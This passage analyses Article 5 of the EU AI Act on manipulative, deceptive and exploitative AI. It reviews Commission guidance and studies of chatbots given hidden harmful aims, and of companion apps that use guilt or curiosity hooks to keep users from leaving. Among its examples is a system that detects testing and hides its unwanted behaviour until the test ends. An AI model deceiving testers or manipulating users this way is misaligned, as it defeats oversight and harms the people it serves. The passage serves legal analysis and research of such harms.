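In paragraph 70, the European Commission defines deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Philosophers often treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but listing it separately in Article 5 may matter because the grammar leaves it unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deception as well. The words "or effect" in the Commission's definition suggest that it does not.

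The Commission's clearest example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative in a scam. The scam works only if the victim is wrong about who is speaking. In paragraph 82, the Commission treats such impersonation as a possible sign that the system has the objective of distorting behaviour.

A chatbot that makes up a fact by mistake can do as much damage as the voice scam. A person who believes an invented claim about a medicine is just as misled, so a literal reading of "effect" would cover both cases. But the Commission is lenient towards such errors because of the current limits of generative AI, especially if the provider has told users about these limits, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health and elections.

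Systems that learn to deceive because it improves their performance fall between the two. The Commission mentions one that detects when someone is testing it, suspends the unwanted behaviour during the test and resumes it afterwards. This deceives the testers, and the decision it distorts might be their decision to release the system. Article 5(1)(a) can still apply, because it covers harm to "another person" as well as to the person whose behaviour changed.

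Separate rules in Article 50 require providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and require deployers to label deepfakes. These measures reduce the risk of deception but do not remove it, because someone who knows they are talking to a machine can still believe a false claim it makes about an investment.

### Nudges and personalised messages

A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Defenders argue that this isn't manipulative, because the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for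 a job out of the door on purpose.

Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative, but this seldom matters under Article 5, since a nudge that benefits people is unlikely to cause significant harm. By contrast, the European Commission treats "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead users or push them into things they did not intend, as manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5 if they are likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act already bans dark patterns on online platforms.

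Psychological targeting goes further than a nudge by fitting the message to the individual. The Commission cites highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique, if they influence the person to the point of significant harm. But it says personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

The evidence that personalisation makes AI-written messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages persuaded people significantly better when tailored to their psychological profile, but also large experiments in 2025 that found only small effects. In the 2025 experiments, the amount of factual information the AI gave mattered most. This makes it hard to recognise manipulation by how persuasive a message is, because a message full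 of facts looks like ordinary persuasion.

### Testing the marks of lawful persuasion

In paragraphs 127 to 133, the European Commission describes several marks of lawful persuasion:

- The system is open about its objectives and how it works.
- It gives relevant and accurate information and helps people evaluate it, though it may also appeal to their emotions.
- Both sides benefit.
- People know about the attempt to influence them and can freely accept or refuse it.
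- The practice complies with other laws, such as those on data protection.

The Commission does not say how many of these a system needs, or which matters most when they conflict. Its own example of manipulation is an easy case. A system reads consumers' emotions without their knowledge or consent and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy, and they pay more as a result. Yet every price on the screen may be accurate, so it would be hard to use the trickery account to explain what is wrong.

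Now suppose the shop discloses the practice and customers formally consent by clicking "accept". The practice still works against their interests. The Commission says that consent must be free and informed, which might settle some cases, but a customer could understand the system fully and still overpay. Article 5 would apply only if customers overpaid by a lot, for example on a large loan.

Uber's messages to its drivers are harder to classify. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that when drivers tried to log off, Uber might show them how close they were to an earnings target and ask whether they were sure they wanted to stop. The message was visible, the sum could be correct and any driver could see what Uber wanted, so by those criteria it was persuasion. But the target was arbitrary, and the message relied on people's reluctance to stop just short of a goal. Klenk would probably call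 that manipulative, since being ten dollars short of a round number gives a driver little reason to continue.

The harm could be serious if a tired driver crashed, which was also the danger in the Commission's 2021 example of an inaudible sound in truck cabs. To apply Article 5, an authority would have to show that the message substantially impaired drivers' ability to decide, not just that some drove longer. It would also have to show that an AI system was involved, and a fixed rule that sends a reminder near a round number might not qualify as one.

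### Two experiments with manipulative chatbots

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three chatbots, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three invented situations about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal troubles, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be cheap at first but require an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

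The neutral chatbot had instructions to act in the user's interest. A second chatbot had a hidden aim of earning points, with 100 for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| Share of choices | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
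|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal troubles: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal troubles: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives a smaller gap for purchases, with harmful shifts of 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the chatbot with only a hidden aim. Switching from one harmful option to another also counts as a harmful shift.

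Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, because adding a list of tactics made little difference. But besides a hidden objective, the chatbot without the list had information about each user's personality traits and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that go with them. And the neutral chatbot gave good advice, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

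The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were much larger, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one group it had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, while in another it had the same goal without those instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could put some of their bonus payment towards their choice.

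| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Investment: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows include only people who initially leaned the other way. The differences in donations and in payments for supplements were small enough to be due to chance. Both chatbots clearly outdid the cards on investments, but perhaps partly because a conversation is more engaging than a card. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the hidden goal from that of the conversation itself.

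### What a gap between the groups proves

People were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so a reliable gap between the groups' choices means that the chatbot changed what some people chose. In the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, the gap between the neutral chatbot and the one with only a hidden aim was 33 percentage points, so about one choice in three turned out differently. This is good evidence that people took decisions they would not otherwise have taken, which is one part of material distortion.

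The other part is that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. A gap alone cannot show this, because accurate and relevant arguments also change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and accept that it may include legitimate persuasion. The case for impairment is stronger in the smaller experiment, because the chatbots steered people towards options that were designed to be worse. In the purchase scenarios, however, 13% of participants whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics.

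To isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers need to compare two chatbots with the same goal, only one of which manipulates. The two AI groups in the DeepMind experiments come closest to this. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot told to use them and 8.8% of responses from the other. But across all three topics, the instruction to manipulate made a reliable difference in only three of 12 comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, although this doesn't establish causation, and the AI judge was right only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. An authority therefore cannot establish distortion by counting manipulative phrases in a chat log.

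Neither experiment shows significant harm, because researchers cannot ethically cause it. Participants in the smaller study made hypothetical choices, and those in the larger one risked at most a few dollars. Companies can more easily provide this evidence, since many compare different versions of a product on real customers. An authority that obtained such a comparison could see how many customers changed their decisions and how much money they lost.

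## Exploiting vulnerability: age, disability and social or economic situation

Under point (a), an authority must show that a system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, which is hard when the system influences people through ordinary conversation. Point (b) depends on who the system affects and whether it exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities. It does not require such a technique or proof of an impaired ability to decide.

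According to paragraph 124 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a system that influences purchases by flashing images too quickly to notice may fall under point (a), while one that sells insurance to older people by exploiting their reduced cognitive capacity may fall under point (b). Point (b) may presumably apply even if the offer contains no false statement.

Some systems fit both point (a) and point (b). Under paragraph 125, authorities should then look to the "dominant aspect" of the exploitation. Point (a) takes precedence if the method works regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities, although the authority should still consider its particular effects on vulnerable users. Point (b) applies if the system targets one of the listed groups or aims to exploit their weaknesses.

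The Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way. Harm is therefore both part of the definition of exploitation and a separate condition of the ban. An authority that has shown that a system made use of a listed vulnerability and caused significant harm has little left to prove about exploitation.

### The three protected grounds

Age covers children, meaning anyone under 18, and older people. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. It closely resembles the talking doll from the 2021 briefings. The toy is unlawful because it exploits children's curiosity and desire for rewards, and because a fall could seriously injure them. This is true even if nothing about the toy is hidden or false and the child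 knows that climbing the furniture earns the reward.

For disability, recital 29 refers to a 2019 accessibility directive, which covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder participation in society. The Commission describes a chatbot that offers mental health support but exploits its users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. The vulnerability must result from the disability, so point (b) would probably not protect a deaf customer who overpays for a loan unless deafness made that customer easier to exploit. The Commission's general remark that impairments make people easier to influence is hard to accept in the case of a wheelchair user reading the same loan offer.

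The third ground covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, both mentioned in recital 29. The Commission adds migrants and refugees, and accepts that temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt may count. It gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. They may accept a predatory loan out of despair, even if the advert states the interest rate correctly.

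### Where the protection stops

Paragraphs 108 to 111 exclude several situations from point (b), some of them only conditionally:

| Situation | Treatment under point (b) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness or a grievance | Not covered, because anyone may experience it, but point (a) may apply |
| Targeting by phone model, size of city or travel habits | Not covered, because these do not determine whether someone is in a specific socio-economic situation |
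| Unintended bias against poor people | Not automatically exploitation |
| An app that disabled people cannot use | Not exploitation, because the app does not target their vulnerabilities |

Despite the exception for bias, the Commission considers it exploitation if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in such a situation, is aware of the serious harm they are likely to suffer and doesn't correct it. For example, a lender might discover the discrimination and the likely harm in an internal audit but leave the system unchanged.

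The distinction between postcodes and phones is less convincing. Both are statistical clues to income, and a model that combines an old phone, a small town and no foreign travel might identify poor people as reliably as a postcode does. The Commission seems to have ordinary marketing in mind. A lender that used the same clues to find desperate customers would have a much weaker defence, especially as authorities should also consider proxies for characteristics such as ethnicity and religion under paragraph 111.

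Excluding loneliness is awkward because lonely people are the most obvious users of companion apps. A lonely 80-year-old may still be covered because of their age, and the Commission says in paragraph 117 that isolation can make the manipulation of older people more effective. But a lonely 40-year-old with no disability or financial trouble has to rely on point (a).

### Fixed groups or a condition anyone can be in

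Many scholars of consumer law reject the idea that only particular groups are vulnerable. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue that most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable online, and they call this digital vulnerability. They attribute it to the design of online shops and apps, the data these collect, and a relationship in which the seller learns more and more about the buyer. Companies can build a "persuasion profile" of each customer, which is a set of estimates of how well different methods of influence work on that person. One customer might give in to countdowns and another to flattery. A system can thus find or even create a weakness in someone who belongs to none of the usual groups.

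The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues more generally that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can be injured or fall ill. But she accepts that how vulnerable people are, and in what way, depends on their economic and social position. Other critics find group labels stigmatising and patronising.

In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), the philosopher Florencia Luna takes a middle position, describing vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove, not as a label attached to a group. A 40-year-old who has just lost a partner, sleeps badly and confides in a chatbot at night has several layers of vulnerability without belonging to any group in Article 5.

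There is also a good case for fixed groups. The legal scholar Norbert Reich wants to keep vulnerability separate from ordinary consumer weakness so that the concept does not become too broad. A post on the legal blog Transformative Private Law calls a context-based account more nuanced but warns that it is complex and potentially ambiguous. A company can tell whether its product appeals to children more easily than it can tell which customers are grieving, and identifying grieving customers might require it to collect even more personal data. Certainty also matters because the fines are so high.

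Transformative Private Law reports that some scholars have proposed a legal presumption that all consumers are vulnerable online. Point (b) of Article 5 requires no proof of impaired decision-making because the groups it covers are assumed to be less able to protect themselves. If the presumption extended point (b) to everyone, authorities would never need to prove impairment, and that requirement in point (a) would serve no purpose. The argument for universal vulnerability is strongest where a system profiles its users, because the company then has the information about individual weaknesses that fixed groups are meant to make unnecessary.

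The European Commission's proposed consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would partly address the critics' concerns. Published on 11 November, it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal's vulnerability test would cover disability, age, credulity and any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This last category could include bereavement and perhaps severe loneliness, but anyone relying on it would have to show impaired judgement, which point (b) does not require of its protected groups. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and it would not change the grounds in the AI Act.

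### What psychology shows about age

The Commission assumes that children and older people find it harder to recognise or resist exploitation. An experiment with robots supports this for young children. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children Conform, Adults Resist*, asked people to compare the lengths of lines while a group of small humanoid robots sometimes gave obviously wrong answers. The 60 adults resisted the robots, although adults did conform to other people. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, got 87% of answers right when alone but 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. A wrong answer about a line has no consequences for a child, so the experiment cannot show how far children would follow a robot into danger.

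Teenagers are a more complicated case. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The capacity for unhurried reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, while psychosocial maturity, which includes self-control, did so only after 18. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up, but its results fit only part of the Commission's account, in which anyone under 18 has a limited ability to understand what is real and what an AI system is for. A 17-year-old may fully understand why an app is designed to hold their attention and still find it harder than an adult to close it.

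The evidence partly contradicts the assumption that older people are more vulnerable. In *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion* (2014), Ross, Grossmann and Schryer reviewed research on consumer fraud and found no compelling evidence that older adults are victims more often than others.

Lin and colleagues (2019) got a less reassuring result in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*. They sent simulated scam emails to 100 younger and 58 older internet users every day for 21 days, without telling them which emails were fake. Of these users, 43% clicked on a link in at least one of the emails, and older women were the most susceptible. Younger users became less likely to click as the study went on, but older users did not.

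These findings are compatible, because the number of victims depends on how often people encounter scams and how much they have learnt to avoid them, as well as on how easily a message fools them. The email experiment is closer to what matters under point (b), but it had few older participants and measured clicks on links rather than serious financial losses. Neither study justifies treating every 70-year-old as vulnerable. The Commission is suitably cautious, saying only that older people "might" have reduced cognitive capacities.

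### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. The Commission says the ban does not cover humanlike, engaging companions that are unlikely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency (paragraph 134). But it regards companions that make users emotionally dependent as potentially harmful (paragraph 88), and it considers children particularly prone to forming attachments to AI (paragraph 105).

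Many companion apps try to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps by holding 200 short conversations with each and then saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, and the researchers picked each goodbye from a prepared list, although the abstract refers to "real farewells".

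In a separate experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They each received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
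| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly farewell, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, although De Freitas and colleagues note that a single short chat may be too little to make anyone feel guilty. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

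Staying an extra minute and a half does not amount to dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) covered a longer period, following 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which AI companions eased loneliness.

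### One app, a lonely adult and a 15-year-old

Suppose a companion app shows its users reproachful messages whenever they try to leave. A 45-year-old who lives alone and a 15-year-old both start spending every evening on it, stop seeing their friends and become anxious when they can't log in.

Loneliness is not a protected ground, so the adult's case depends on point (a). The reproaches are plausibly a manipulative technique. It is harder to show that they appreciably impaired the adult's ability to decide, because people in the experiment usually saw what the chatbot was doing and said they wanted to leave. But Recital 29 covers people who notice an influence and cannot resist it. An authority would need something like months of usage records in which the adult repeatedly tried to stop and failed, and would also have to show that serious harm was likely.

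Under point (b), the 15-year-old's case needs no proof of impairment, and harm is easier to establish. In paragraph 116, the European Commission describes a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children, with harms that include increased anxiety and dependency. The Commission says a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children.

But the app uses the same reproaches on everyone. If its method works regardless of age, paragraph 125 suggests that point (a) takes precedence for the teenager too, and the authority would again have to prove impairment. Point (b) would clearly apply if the company marketed the app to teenagers or the system adapted its reproaches to them. The Commission's preference for point (a) is hard to justify here, because the Act also bans exploitation that merely has the effect of distorting behaviour. Under that preference, a company could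 also weaken the protection of children by treating adults just as badly.

Some children already confide in generative AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. This figure doesn't measure how easily AI influences them.

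A proposed law would deal with the teenager's case more directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on certain social media and video platforms by themselves. The technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Companion and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Under these rules, an authority could act on likely dependency without first showing that the app distorted a decision.

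Roeingh doubts that providers can tell when attachment turns into dependency, because each message may be harmless and the problem may appear only after weeks or months. The proposal would also generally bar chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations. A chatbot that forgets feels less like a friend, but it could also miss suicidal thoughts that a child mentioned the night before, so the proposal makes an exception for safety.

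The KIDS Act would not help the 45-year-old. The Digital Fairness Act might, because it would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers of any age. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's reproachful goodbye is part of the interface.
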